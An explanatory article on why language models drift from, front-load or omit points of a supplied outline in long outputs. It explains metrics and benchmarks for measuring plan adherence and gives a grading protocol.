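# How language models lose track of a supplied plan in long outputs, and how to make them keep using it

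## How a model uses a plan it has been given

A large language model is a program that continues text. People often give it a plan before it starts, such as an outline for an article, a chapter list for a book, or the phases of a programming job. Here, a *plan* is any guidance supplied in advance about what a long output should contain or do, and in what order. A *plan point* is one item in the plan, usually one sentence of an outline. Models tend to follow the plan closely at the start of the output, sometimes too closely, and less closely later on. Researchers have found this pattern in short news articles, book-length text and long runs of software work, and have tried several ways to prevent it.

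### One token at a time

Models work in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words (a thousand tokens of English come to roughly 750 words). To produce the next token, a model takes all the text available to it, the *context*, and computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Three candidates with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the context and repeats the computation. The context holds only the request and the plan at the start, but after 700 tokens of output it also holds all of that output.

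*Attention* is the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. *Hierarchical Text Generation using an Outline* (2018) describes how the network scores its current state against its representation of each token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the representations. The raw scores are called "attention logits" to distinguish them from the logits for the next word. In current models, attention covers both the plan and the generated text, so the two share a fixed total weight.

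Developers can get a model to write from an outline in two ways. They can *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on outlines paired with finished texts, or they can use *prompting* alone, which means describing the task in the context. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) did both in *Advancing Precise Outline-Conditioned Text Generation with Task Duality and Explicit Outline Control*. In their basic prompt, they ask ChatGPT for a news report of a stated number of words, then supply the first sentence and the outline. The prompt doesn't specify how to spread the outline over the report.

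Either way, the same formula describes the generation. Write o for the outline, x for the opening and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the output:

P(y | o, x) = ∏ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, o, x), for t = 1 to n

The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the outline, the opening and all the tokens generated before it. The outline, o, is the same in every factor, whether the model is predicting token 5 or token 700. No variable records which plan points the text has already covered, so the network has to infer this again at every step from the tokens y₁ … yₜ₋₁.

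*Globally Coherent Text Generation with Neural Checklist Models* (Kiddon, Zettlemoyer and Choi, 2016) gave a recurrent network, a design that predates today's models, an explicit record of which planned items it had used. The network wrote recipes from a title and a list of ingredients. Its checklist was a vector with one entry per ingredient. Each entry started at 0 and moved towards 1 as the recipe mentioned the ingredient, and the network chose each new ingredient from those whose entries were still low. Two networks without a checklist used 22.8% and 26.9% of the listed ingredients. The checklist network used 67.9%, and a version that rewrote its recipe to add missing ingredients used 83.4%.

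Part of this result came from a training signal that marked where real recipes mention each ingredient. When Kiddon and colleagues removed that signal but kept the checklist, the share fell to 38.9%. A strong enough network can also manage without a checklist by inferring from the text what remains to be done. Still, the recipes in the training data averaged only 102 tokens, so a network can lose track of a list even in a short output.

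### Rough and precise outlines

Li and colleagues distinguish *rough* outlines, made of keywords or phrases, from *precise* ones, made of sentences. In one of their examples, a story about a man named Vivek, the rough outline includes "entire village" and "rectangular piece of glass". In the precise outline, Vivek finds a portrait of his dead father and hides it under a loose brick. His wife Padma, who suspects an affair, then smashes it and badly injures her hand. The keywords could fit many unrelated stories, whereas the precise outline gives specific events that a reader can check for, and it constrains their order, since Padma can't smash the portrait before Vivek finds it.

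It is harder to check whether a model followed a plan when the plan is an unordered list of phrases. *PlotMachines* (Rashkin, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) used outlines of this kind, made of three- to eight-word phrases that an algorithm extracted from existing stories using word frequency and co-occurrence. Human raters judged that GROVER, a language model of the time, used the outline more than the PlotMachines system did, but they preferred PlotMachines on narrative flow and ordering. A count of phrases over fifty outlines partly explains this. In the human-written plots, each outline point appeared in about one paragraph on average, while GROVER mentioned each point in roughly twice as many. GROVER also often finished a story and began a new one partway through the document. A model can therefore be rated as using a list of phrases more just because it repeats them more, and raters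 can't mark the order of the points as wrong because the outline doesn't specify one.

Sentence outlines allow closer checks of *plan adherence*, which is how far the output covers the plan's points in the right places and in the right order. They also have limits. For news, Li and colleagues used the highlights that journalists had written for each article as the outline. These highlights summarize a finished article, which makes them a slightly odd plan for writing it. Li and colleagues also note that the highlights reveal less about order than the outlines GPT-4 wrote for their fiction.

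### Front-loading, drift and omission

"The model ignored my outline" can describe quite different faults.

*Front-loading* means covering most or all of the plan points in the first part of the output and then continuing without them. Li and colleagues report that models tend to repeat the whole outline at the start of the text and then continue with only their own earlier output as a guide. A reader who checks the text against a list of the points would miss this problem, because every point appears.

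*Drift* is a gradual fall in how closely the output matches the plan. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *DOC*, encountered it while training a small auxiliary model to keep each passage of a story on its outline point. Their first training examples were passages that either matched a point throughout or didn't match it at all. With the resulting model, longer passages began on topic and then strayed.

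In *omission*, a plan point never appears in the text. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, generated stories from outlines of only three points, and some of the stories still left out parts of the outline. In *early stopping*, plan points are missing because the text ends before it reaches them. The two are easy to confuse. Rashkin and colleagues found that an older model, Fusion, tended to leave out portions of the outline, and they suggest this may be because it was originally designed for vaguer prompts. But Fusion's outputs were also short, with an average length of 191 against 330 for the human-written plots, so some of the missing points may be due to early stopping.

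A thirty-sentence article written from a three-point plan can be front-loaded, with the points in sentences 2, 3 and 4. It can drift, with the points in sentences 5, 15 and 25 and the last barely recognisable. It can also stop early, with no faults up to sentence 18 but no third point. Counting the points that appear catches the missing one but gives the front-loaded article full marks. To detect front-loading, an evaluator has to check where each point appears, which later studies do with similarity scores.

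### The butter-cookie article

Li and colleagues print one case in full, and the original article is available for comparison. Chang and Stevens (2015), in *Hong Kong's underground cookie trade*, reported for CNN on a craze for tins of butter cookies from a shop called Jenny's. The outline has three points:

- Tourists and locals queue for several hours to buy the cookies.
- Some people are in the queue for pay, and sellers then offer the cookies at a mark-up of up to 70%.
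- Food frenzies have also taken place in other parts of the world.

The models also received the article's first sentence, about a black market that has nothing to do with fake Apple Watches or iPhones.

The journalists spread the plan points across their text and surrounded each with material of its own. The text has twelve sentences, excluding the photo caption. The queue appears in the third sentence, the paid queuers and the mark-up in the sixth, and the wider world in the ninth and tenth. In between, the journalists describe knock-off cookies, the crowded little shop, and old women with paper signs who hurry away when cameras approach.

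BART, which Li and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task, produced fourteen sentences and used up the plan in the first four. The second sentence covers the queue, the third covers the paid queuers and the resale at 70%, and the fourth covers the frenzies elsewhere. After a line about Kit Kats in Japan and bagels in New York, there is a question about what drives such desires and a claim that the cookies are a testament to the power of taste. The next two sentences repeat the claim and then the question. The plan points then return in a different order, with the resale at 70% first and the queue second. The text ends with the statement that the craze goes beyond the shop's door, which is how a writer would normally begin the third point.

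The 2023 version of ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, did better. Of its seventeen sentences, the third to fifth cover the queue, the tenth and eleventh cover the hired queuers and the mark-up, and the thirteenth and fourteenth cover pineapple cakes in Taiwan and macarons in Paris. The eighth sentence, about Hong Kong not being the only place with food frenzies, is a slip, and the ninth opens with "However" and returns to Hong Kong. The last three sentences add nothing from the plan. They contain a question about what drives the desire for specific foods and another description of the cookies as a testament to the power of taste.

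This is a single article, chosen to illustrate the problem, and it makes ChatGPT look slightly better than it is. Li and colleagues used similarity scores to compare outline points with the sentences of a ChatGPT text, and found the plan concentrated near the beginning of that text too.

### A short history, up to 2023

The systems in this history are old, and current models are far more capable. Early models mostly failed to use their guidance at all. For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) collected 303,358 human stories with the short prompts that had inspired them, and found that standard networks trained on these pairs made little use of the prompt. They then trained a second network on top of a finished first one, so that the second could focus on what the first had failed to learn. This made judges about 7% more accurate at matching stories to prompts.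 The attention weights in their story model stayed on the same few salient words of the prompt from one step to the next, whereas in machine translation attention tends to move to a different source word at each step. One would expect attention to move in a model that was working through a plan.

Researchers began using rough outlines at about the same time. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Plan-And-Write*, had a model first produce a storyline of five single words and then write a five-sentence story from it. *Hierarchical Text Generation using an Outline* instead used whole sentences from Wikipedia articles as the outline. This made the model much better at predicting the real articles, lowering its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 30.96 to 20.49. But human readers saw no benefit in the articles the model wrote, rating their coherence at 3.14 out of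 5 with the outline and 3.36 without, a difference too small to be meaningful with about 27 articles per model. For one of the best-rated articles, the model was given an outline about a basketball coach but wrote a biography of a baseball player, copying a sentence from the outline word for word.

By 2020 the complaint had shifted to structure. *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020) described machine-written narrative as fluent sentence by sentence but lacking overall cohesion, and focused on generating better plots to write from. Rashkin and colleagues brought back something like the recipe checklist, using a memory that recorded which outline phrases the story had used and was updated after every paragraph. Removing this memory lowered the overlap with human-written stories on all three of their datasets. *Outline to Story* (2021) proposed writing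 from a sequence of events as a test of fine-grained control, on the grounds that users of large models could otherwise steer only a text's opening or its global properties.

GPT-3 then made it possible to generate stories without task-specific training for the writing step. Yang and colleagues used it in *Re3*, which builds a new prompt for each passage and includes the current outline point. Its stories were 2,000 to 2,500 words long, roughly ten times the length of earlier machine-written stories. Readers judged 60% of them to have a coherent plot, compared with 45.7% when GPT-3 continued from the premise and its own recent text. *DOC* followed within months, with more detailed outlines and stories of about 3,500 words. Yang and colleagues found that including future outline items in the prompt could also cause front-loading, with events happening too early.

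In 2023, Li and colleagues named the uneven use of outlines "imbalanced outline utilization" and proposed ways to measure it. They kept their texts to about a thousand tokens because judging the quality of longer ones depends heavily on human readers, who are slow and expensive.

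## Measuring where in a text the plan is used

Li and colleagues (2024) use similarity scores to locate each plan point in a text, then summarize the result in three numbers. Many evaluators in 2025 and 2026 instead use a second language model to check the text against a list of points, which avoids some weaknesses of similarity scores but introduces others.

### The similarity grid

The procedure first splits the output into numbered sentences. A similarity function then scores each sentence against each plan point. The scores form a grid with one row per plan point and one column per sentence, so a thirty-sentence article with a three-point plan gives ninety cells.

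If the text follows its plan, the high scores run roughly along a diagonal, from the first point at the upper left to the last point at the lower right. In a front-loaded text, every row has its high scores at the left. A row with no high score suggests that the text omits that point, and peaks that get weaker from row to row suggest drift.

The grid depends on the similarity function, which Li and colleagues don't name. One option is to count shared words. Another is to use a neural network that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and then compare the lists.

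The choice matters for ChatGPT's version of the butter-cookie article. Sentence 8, the slip, shares the words "food frenzies have taken" with the third plan point. The passage that develops the point starts at sentence 13, which describes similar phenomena across the globe and shares almost no words with the plan. Counting shared words would therefore place the third point at sentence 8, before the second point, while most readers would place it at sentence 13.

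### Peak-value Distance

The simplest of the three measures is Peak-value Distance (PD). Call the number of the sentence that best matches plan point a its peak, Pₐ. For a plan with m points, PD is the average distance between the peaks of two different points:

PD = 1 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ |Pₐ − P_b|, summed over all ordered pairs of different points a and b

Suppose a plan's three points peak at sentences 1, 2 and 3. The distances between each pair of peaks are 1, 1 and 2, so PD, their mean, is 1.33. If the points peak at sentences 2, 10 and 18, the distances are 8, 8 and 16, and PD is 10.67. Li and colleagues interpret a higher PD as more even use of the plan.

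The score doesn't depend on the order in which a text covers the points, because the formula uses absolute differences. A text that covers them in reverse, at sentences 18, 10 and 2, also gets 10.67. With three points, the position of the middle peak doesn't affect the score either, because the three distances always add up to twice the distance between the outermost peaks. A text with peaks at 2, 3 and 18 therefore gets 10.67 as well.

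PD also grows with the length of the text. Locating the points by hand in the three versions of the cookie article gives these values:

| Version | Sentences | Peaks | PD | PD divided by sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN article | 12 | 3, 6, 9 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| BART | 14 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 5, 10, 13 | 5.33 | 0.31 |

ChatGPT scores higher than the journalists on raw PD, but only because its text is longer. Dividing by the number of sentences removes the advantage. Locating the third peak by word count would move it to sentence 8 and lower ChatGPT's PD from 5.33 to 3.33.

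A more serious problem is that a text can get a high PD without using the plan. Every row of the grid has a best match, even when all its scores are poor, and in an unrelated text the position of that match is roughly random. Two random positions in a thirty-sentence text are about ten sentences apart on average. An article on the wrong subject would therefore get a PD of around 10, which is higher than the average for the human-written news articles below.

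### Distribution Variation and Consistency Degree

Distribution Variation (DV) uses whole rows of the grid instead of only their peaks. It treats each row as a distribution, which one can get by dividing every score in the row by the row's total. Call the distribution for point a Dₐ. DV is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, over all pairs of points:

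DV = 1 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ KL(Dₐ, D_b), where KL(Dₐ, D_b) = Σ Dₐ(k) × log(Dₐ(k) / D_b(k)), summed over sentences k

In a text of four sentences with a two-point plan, the first point might have the distribution 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 over the sentences and the second 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7 × log 7 − 0.1 × log 7, or about 1.17, in both directions, so DV is 1.17. If the two distributions were identical, DV would be 0.

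If the second point's match moves from sentence 2 to sentence 4, DV is still 1.17. The sum treats all sentences alike, so reordering a text's sentences doesn't change its DV. DV measures whether the plan points have sentences of their own, wherever those sentences are. A front-loaded text can still have a low DV, for instance when one opening sentence covers several points or when everything after the opening is about equally related to all of them. But a text that gives each point one clear sentence at the start and then stops following the plan can have a high DV.

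The divergence is infinite if a cell in D_b is zero where Dₐ is positive. Zeros are common when the similarity function counts shared words, so the evaluator has to add a small constant to every cell, and the result depends on that constant.

Consistency Degree (CD) doesn't use the grid. Li and colleagues give ChatGPT the finished text, without the plan, and ask it to write an outline. They then compare this outline with the original plan using Rouge-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its recall form, which is the one they describe:

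CD = 100 × (length of the longest common sequence) / (number of words in the plan)

A plan point might read "Tourists and locals queue for several hours", and the recovered outline "Locals and tourists wait for several hours". The longest sequence of words they share in the same order, such as "and for several hours", has four of the seven words, so the score is 57 even though the sentences mean the same thing. Because word order matters, CD responds to plan points that are recovered in the wrong order, unlike PD and DV. But it doesn't show where in the text the plan points appear. If a text covers the whole plan near its start, a good summary of it may well still list every point.

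### Two datasets and the scores without any control

Li and colleagues applied the measures to two datasets. One of them, CDM, pairs CNN and Daily Mail news stories with their highlights. It has 287,113 articles for training, 13,378 for validation and 1,149 for testing. The test articles are a 10% sample of the original test set. The average article has 781 tokens and the average plan has 56.

The fiction dataset, WPOG, draws on 5% of the prompts and stories that Fan and colleagues collected in 2018. GPT-4 wrote an outline of each story, and stories longer than 1,024 tokens were dropped. This left 6,982 stories for training and 866 each for validation and testing. The stories average 543 tokens and the plans 165. A WPOG plan is therefore about 30% as long as its story, compared with 7% in CDM, so a model that begins by restating the plan uses up a good part of the story's length.

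The scores before any attempt at control were:

| Text | CDM: DV | CDM: PD | CDM: CD | WPOG: DV | WPOG: PD | WPOG: CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, fine-tuned | 2.21 | 1.09 | 14.74 | 1.97 | 1.42 | 10.94 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, prompted | 2.63 | 3.44 | 18.96 | 2.37 | 2.01 | 16.93 |
| Human | 3.16 | 8.67 | 29.62 | 2.89 | 6.73 | 22.63 |

All three measures rank the texts in the same order on both datasets, and the gaps in PD are large. BART averages 1.09 on CDM, below the 1.33 that three plan points in three neighbouring sentences would give, so either several points often had the same best-matching sentence or many of the plans had only two points. ChatGPT's PD is about 40% of the human PD on news and 30% on stories. Some of these gaps may come from differences in text length, since PD isn't adjusted for it.

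Each plan is a summary of the human text, so the scores in the human rows show what a text looks like when every plan point has a natural place in it. They don't measure how well people write to a plan. They also give a realistic upper range for CD, since even these texts score below 30 out of 100.

### Disagreements and the human check

The measures no longer agree when more models are compared. Li and colleagues also tested Vicuna-13B, an open model, on CDM by prompting it without further training. It scored slightly worse than BART-base on DV (2.14 against 2.21) but far better on PD (2.90 against 1.09). GPT-2-large scored better than BART-base on both DV (2.35) and PD (1.74), but worse on CD (12.57 against 14.74).

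The formulas allow for this. We would expect Vicuna's pattern from fairly flat rows whose highest cells happen to be far apart. Such rows could come from a text that spreads the plan out and paraphrases it heavily, or from one that barely uses it, and the averages can't distinguish between the two.

To see whether the measures match readers' impressions, Li and colleagues had ten graduate students rate texts generated from 20 sampled outlines. The texts came from BART and ChatGPT, each with and without the team's two control methods combined. The students rated them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including completeness, relevance, closure and whether the text followed the order of the outline. The ratings and the automatic measures both favoured the controlled versions. CD came closest to the ratings for outline order, and DV matched the human ratings better than PD did.

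This support is thin because there are only four systems' averages to compare, and each comparison within a pair has just two possible outcomes. The check supports using the measures to detect a large difference between two versions of a system, but it doesn't show that they can rank individual texts. DV's better match is a little surprising because DV doesn't account for position. Perhaps readers mainly noticed whether each point had its own passage.

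### What similarity can't detect

Paraphrase lowers a similarity score without lowering adherence, as with the cookie frenzies across the globe. Functions that compare meanings reduce this problem, but they don't help much with contradiction. The sentence "Nobody has to hire people to stand in line for the cookies" contradicts the second plan point, but it would still score high in that point's row because it has the same subject and nearly the same words.

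A similarity score also poorly measures how fully a text develops a point. A sentence that repeats the plan word for word gets the highest possible score, while a two-page scene that develops the same point through dialogue and incident may contain no sentence that closely resembles the plan. The measures can therefore favour restating the plan instead of writing from it, as front-loaded texts do.

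### Grading by a language model

A language model can read for meaning, so evaluators have increasingly turned the plan into a checklist and asked a model to judge each item. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a study of AI-written research plans, similarly used a model to grade each plan against a rubric, section by section because a single request for the whole document could exceed the model's input limit. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) rated each chapter of a generated book against the plan for that chapter on a scale from 1 to 7, then converted the score linearly into a percentage, so that a 4 becomes 50%. One score per chapter can show a decline over a book but not front-loading within a chapter.

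Verdicts can also include a category for contradiction. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI agents look for flaws in software design proposals. They earn credit for findings that match an item on the experts' list, are penalized for findings that contradict the list, and get nothing for other findings.

*RubricEval* (2026), from researchers at Fudan University, uses 3,486 judgments, each on whether a response met a single criterion, to test how accurate model graders are. GPT-4o, by then an old model but still a common grader, was right on 55.97% of the hard cases. Graders were more accurate when they judged one criterion at a time instead of the whole checklist at once, and when they were asked to reason explicitly.

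*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes a test similar to checking whether a text covers the points in a plan. Three inexpensive current models judged whether each required element was present in students' chemistry answers, and they agreed with the teaching assistants' labels in 76% to 79% of cases. The answers were short, so length doesn't explain the errors.

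Taking a vote among several graders helps less than one would hope because their mistakes overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where a different kind of grader, a classifier called Jev that returns only probabilities, was most confidently wrong. In those cases, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors.

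Whether a text includes a point of the plan and how fully it develops that point need to be judged separately. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one condition, the prompt spelled out the four steps of the legal test, in effect a four-point plan. Three law students and three models judged whether each step appeared in the assessments and rated how fully it was carried out on a five-point scale.

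The graders agreed with the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present, but the students found the steps present in about 98% of cases, so a grader that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. The graders' scores for how fully the text carried out each step correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Part of this weak correlation is noise in the human ratings, because nearly all the students' scores were at the top of the scale and their exact values varied.

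Long texts make superficial coverage more convincing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The best combination of model and instructions agreed with the human judgments 67% of the time, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56%. In one case, a response of about 12,000 tokens spent only a few sentences on the question a chemist had asked. The grader gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

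Most of these tasks involved judging overall quality, which is harder than looking for a stated plan point, so the percentages probably understate how well a point-by-point check can work. Accuracy generally fell with length on only three of the six datasets Chen and colleagues used. When they asked graders to choose between two texts, swapping the order reversed the preference in 11% to 79% of the creative-writing pairs, depending on the model. Grading one text at a time avoids that problem.

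Graders can be too strict as well as too generous. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters accepted 72.0% of a model's answers to questions about statutes, while the grader accepted 62.1%. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that the raters accepted, for example because a correct answer wasn't specific enough. An evaluator who relied on such a grader would report departures from the plan that readers wouldn't notice.

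A grader that works well on human writing may also work less well on the machine writing it is supposed to check. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared graders with human labels on fifty items from professional situation reports and fifty from machine-written ones. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One grader's kappa fell from 0.762 on the professional reports to 0.470 on the machine-written ones, and another's fell from 0.861 to 0.730.

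*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) studied AI agents revising research reports. Two of its authors agreed with at least 95% of a grader's verdicts on whether reports met given criteria. But they checked only 60 verdicts, and they saw the grader's verdict before deciding whether they agreed, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

### A protocol for measuring plan use

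It is safest to have a model find the passages and a program do the arithmetic. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) contains a suitable grading template, which numbers the sentences and requires a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each checklist item, with sentence numbers and exact quotations as evidence. For plan adherence, the sentence numbers also show where the text uses the plan, which a plain checklist leaves out. One workable procedure follows.

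1. Write each plan point as one sentence that a reader could find true or false of the text. Split any point that contains two events. Record the intended order.
2. Number the sentences of the output from beginning to end. If the text is too long for one request, grade it in sections but keep the continuous numbering.
3. Send the grader one plan point at a time. Ask whether the text omits it, mentions it, develops it or contradicts it, and ask for the numbers and exact words of all the sentences that deal with it. Have a program confirm that each quotation occurs in the sentence the grader cites.
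4. For each point, record the first mention and the start of the passage that develops it. ChatGPT's third cookie point would have sentence 8 for the first and sentence 13 for the second.
5. Report the share of points that the text develops, and separately the share that it only mentions. Calculate PD from the developed passages alone and divide it by the number of sentences. Add the share of pairs of points that come in the planned order, which is 100% for peaks at 2, 10 and 18 and 0% for the reverse.
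6. Report how much of the text remains after the last new plan point appears. In BART's cookie article it is ten sentences out of fourteen, and in the CNN article it is three out of twelve. This figure often shows front-loading more plainly than PD.
7. Run the same text against a plan written for a different text. If the grader finds many of those points, its verdicts on the real plan are too generous. For a similarity grid, this comparison shows how high PD gets by chance.
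8. Have people label at least a hundred pairs of plan point and output without seeing the grader's verdicts. Use outputs from the system under test, include late passages, and make sure that a fair number of the points really are missing. With a hundred labels, an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Report false acceptances and false rejections separately.
9. Compare systems on outputs of similar length, and generate several outputs per plan, because one sample can be front-loaded by chance.

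## How much adherence falls as outputs grow

Li and colleagues kept their texts to about a thousand tokens. Later studies cover texts from a few thousand words to whole books, and most find that models follow their instructions less well as the output grows. How much adherence falls depends heavily on whether a study counts stopping early as a failure to follow the plan.

### Chapter by chapter through a book

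Zierstek and colleagues, at the company Pageshift Entertainment, trained the language model Ministral 3 14B on about 6,000 public-domain books. The model turns the user's prompt into a short preview of the book, turns the preview into a plan for the whole book, writes the first chapter, and then plans and writes the later ones. They tested the model on 360 prompts, 240 for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction, and compared every chapter with its plan.

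Chapter 1 scored 73.1% and chapter 2 scored 65.4%. Later chapters declined unevenly, with averages between 37.2% and 65.5%, and the last chapter evaluated scored 50.8%. On the underlying scale from 1 to 7, the score fell from about 5.4 in chapter 1 to about 4.0 in the last chapter. Zierstek and colleagues consider the result too low for reliable book-length writing.

The drop in adherence from chapter 1 to chapter 2 probably has little to do with length. The model plans chapter 1 directly from the book plan and writes it before planning any other chapter, so chapter 1 is more closely linked to the book plan than the rest. Adherence falls 14.6 percentage points from chapter 2 to the end of the book, compared with 22.3 from chapter 1.

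The model also writes its own plans, so a low score is ambiguous. The text of chapter 20 may have strayed from a good plan, or the plan may have contradicted earlier events in the story, making it sensible to depart from it. In the training examples, each later chapter comes with its own plan and scene breakdown. If the generated books keep that order, chapter 20 is about as close to its plan as chapter 2 is, so distance from the plan can't fully explain the fall in adherence. Chapter 20 and its plan do, however, have more text before them.

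Zierstek and colleagues also measured how much survives from one planning stage to the next:

| Stages compared | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Preview and book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Book plan and first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

The largest loss comes between the preview and the book plan, before the model has written any prose. The bottom-row scores are harder to interpret because a first chapter can carry out only part of a plan for a whole book. The first chapters scored much higher against their own chapter plans, at the 73.1% reported above.

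These results come from one fairly small model with unusual training. Zierstek and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but only on the writing quality of first chapters, for instance whether a mystery stays open. They didn't measure how well those two models follow a plan over a book.

### Constraints in up to 500 sections

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-written plans by writing the instructions themselves, as He, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*. Their benchmark, VOLTBench, asks for stories, diaries, building designs or code in 5 to 500 sections. In one set of tests, randomly chosen sections must begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword or keep to a given theme. The number of these constrained sections rises from 1 in the smallest test to 100 in the largest.

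Most models handled up to 50 sections. Beyond 100 sections, the results leveled off, and Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections in the 500-section task than in the 200-section one. No model produced more than 40 of the 100 constrained sections in the longest task. LongWriter, a model trained specifically for long outputs, failed at every length.

The graphs show the number of correct sections, although He and colleagues describe the success rate as flattening. The number required keeps rising as the text grows, so a flat count means a falling rate. If one section in five carried a constraint, a model that got 20 of those sections right would score 20 out of 20 on a 100-section text and 20 out of 100 on a 500-section text.

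Much of this fall may come from models stopping early. In a 100-section task without the extra constraints, DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 21 sections on average and GPT-4o mini wrote 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections in every run, so it was the most consistent model in the comparison but also one of the least useful. Every model failed to complete requests for more than 50 sections. A model that stopped at section 200 of 500 would reach only about 40 of 100 randomly placed constraints, so even the ceiling of 40 could occur with perfect adherence up to the point where the text ends.

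He and colleagues also found stranger failures, which their decoding method, GLoBo, tries to prevent. A model asked to write forty diary entries instead wrote a fantasy story that went through chapters 1 to 10 in order and then jumped to chapter 40. In another story, the grammar began to fail in chapter 19, and by chapter 21 the text was an endless string of near-synonyms such as "greatly esteemed" and "highly revered". The failure under the theme constraint was closer to drift, as later sections continued the existing story instead of taking up their assigned themes.

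These models are all old or small by late-2026 standards. The proprietary ones date from 2024, and most of the open ones have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

### Missing sections and broken instructions

*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, separates early stopping from failure to follow instructions. It gives models tasks such as writing a year's diary or designing a skyscraper floor by floor, with target lengths of 16,000 tokens for the short versions and 32,000 for the long ones. Each task includes five instructions that each apply to a single place, one that applies to a range, and one that recurs. For a skyscraper, these might require an aerial gym on the 34th floor, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th.

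Wu and colleagues report three percentages: the share of requested sections the model completed, the share of instructions it carried out in the sections that exist in the output, and the share it carried out of all instructions, counting those for missing sections as failures. Some of the results are below, with the 16,000-token score before the arrow and the 32,000-token score after it.

| Model | Sections completed | Instructions met where the section exists | Instructions met overall |
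|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% → 77.6% | 23.4% → 28.9% | 22.0% → 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% → 63.1% | 34.4% → 43.3% | 29.2% → 26.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% → 60.5% | 34.4% → 36.3% | 27.2% → 20.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 94.3% → 66.2% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 27.1% → 21.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% (short only) | 34.8% (short only) | 33.4% (short only) |

All eleven models that Wu and colleagues tested at both lengths scored higher on the sections they wrote when the target was longer. Overall scores fell because the models left out more sections. Similarly, GPT-4o followed instructions better than GPT-4o mini in the sections it wrote (42.9% against 34.8%) but scored lower overall (24.4% against 33.4%) because it often supplied a few sample entries instead of the full text.

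Adherence may still decline within each text. Wu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against position, and it dropped markedly after about 4,000 tokens and kept falling towards 16,000. If the models skipped mostly late sections, the remaining sections would come from the part of the text where adherence was still good, which could explain why their scores rose. The plots might also include missing sections as failures, in which case early stopping would by itself produce some of the decline.

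The overall scores in the table fall by 1 to 7 percentage points when the length doubles. That drop is small next to the general failure rate, since even the best model in the short version missed two thirds of its instructions. Models did best on instructions about single places, slightly worse on ranges and much worse on recurring events, which require them to keep count. These models are from 2024 or earlier.

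A separate benchmark, also named *LongGenBench* (2024), tested whether models fail because they can't read long contexts, which include everything they have written so far. It paired long inputs with either short or long answers. Performance dropped when the answers had to be long, which suggests that writing was the main difficulty. Wu and colleagues found a moderate correlation between scores for reading long inputs and scores for writing long outputs (0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000), but they compared only five models, so those figures are rough.

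Models can also write much less than a benchmark requests. In *LongWeave* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 874 tokens for a target of 1,000, and 1,585 for a target of 8,000. A low score at the 8,000-token target may therefore come from a text of about 1,600 tokens that is missing most of its parts.

### What is known about the models of 2026

Current models write much more. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged about 7,100 words without a length cap. Some models now write too much. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded a 3,000-word cap in all 30 of its briefs and Claude Opus 5 in 27 of 30, while GPT-6 Astra stayed under it in all 50. These figures don't show whether the later parts of the briefs followed any plan.

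Some recent models still have difficulty producing a requested length in a single pass. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) asked models for 10,000-word stories and accepted any within 20% of that length. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 74% of first attempts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 21%.

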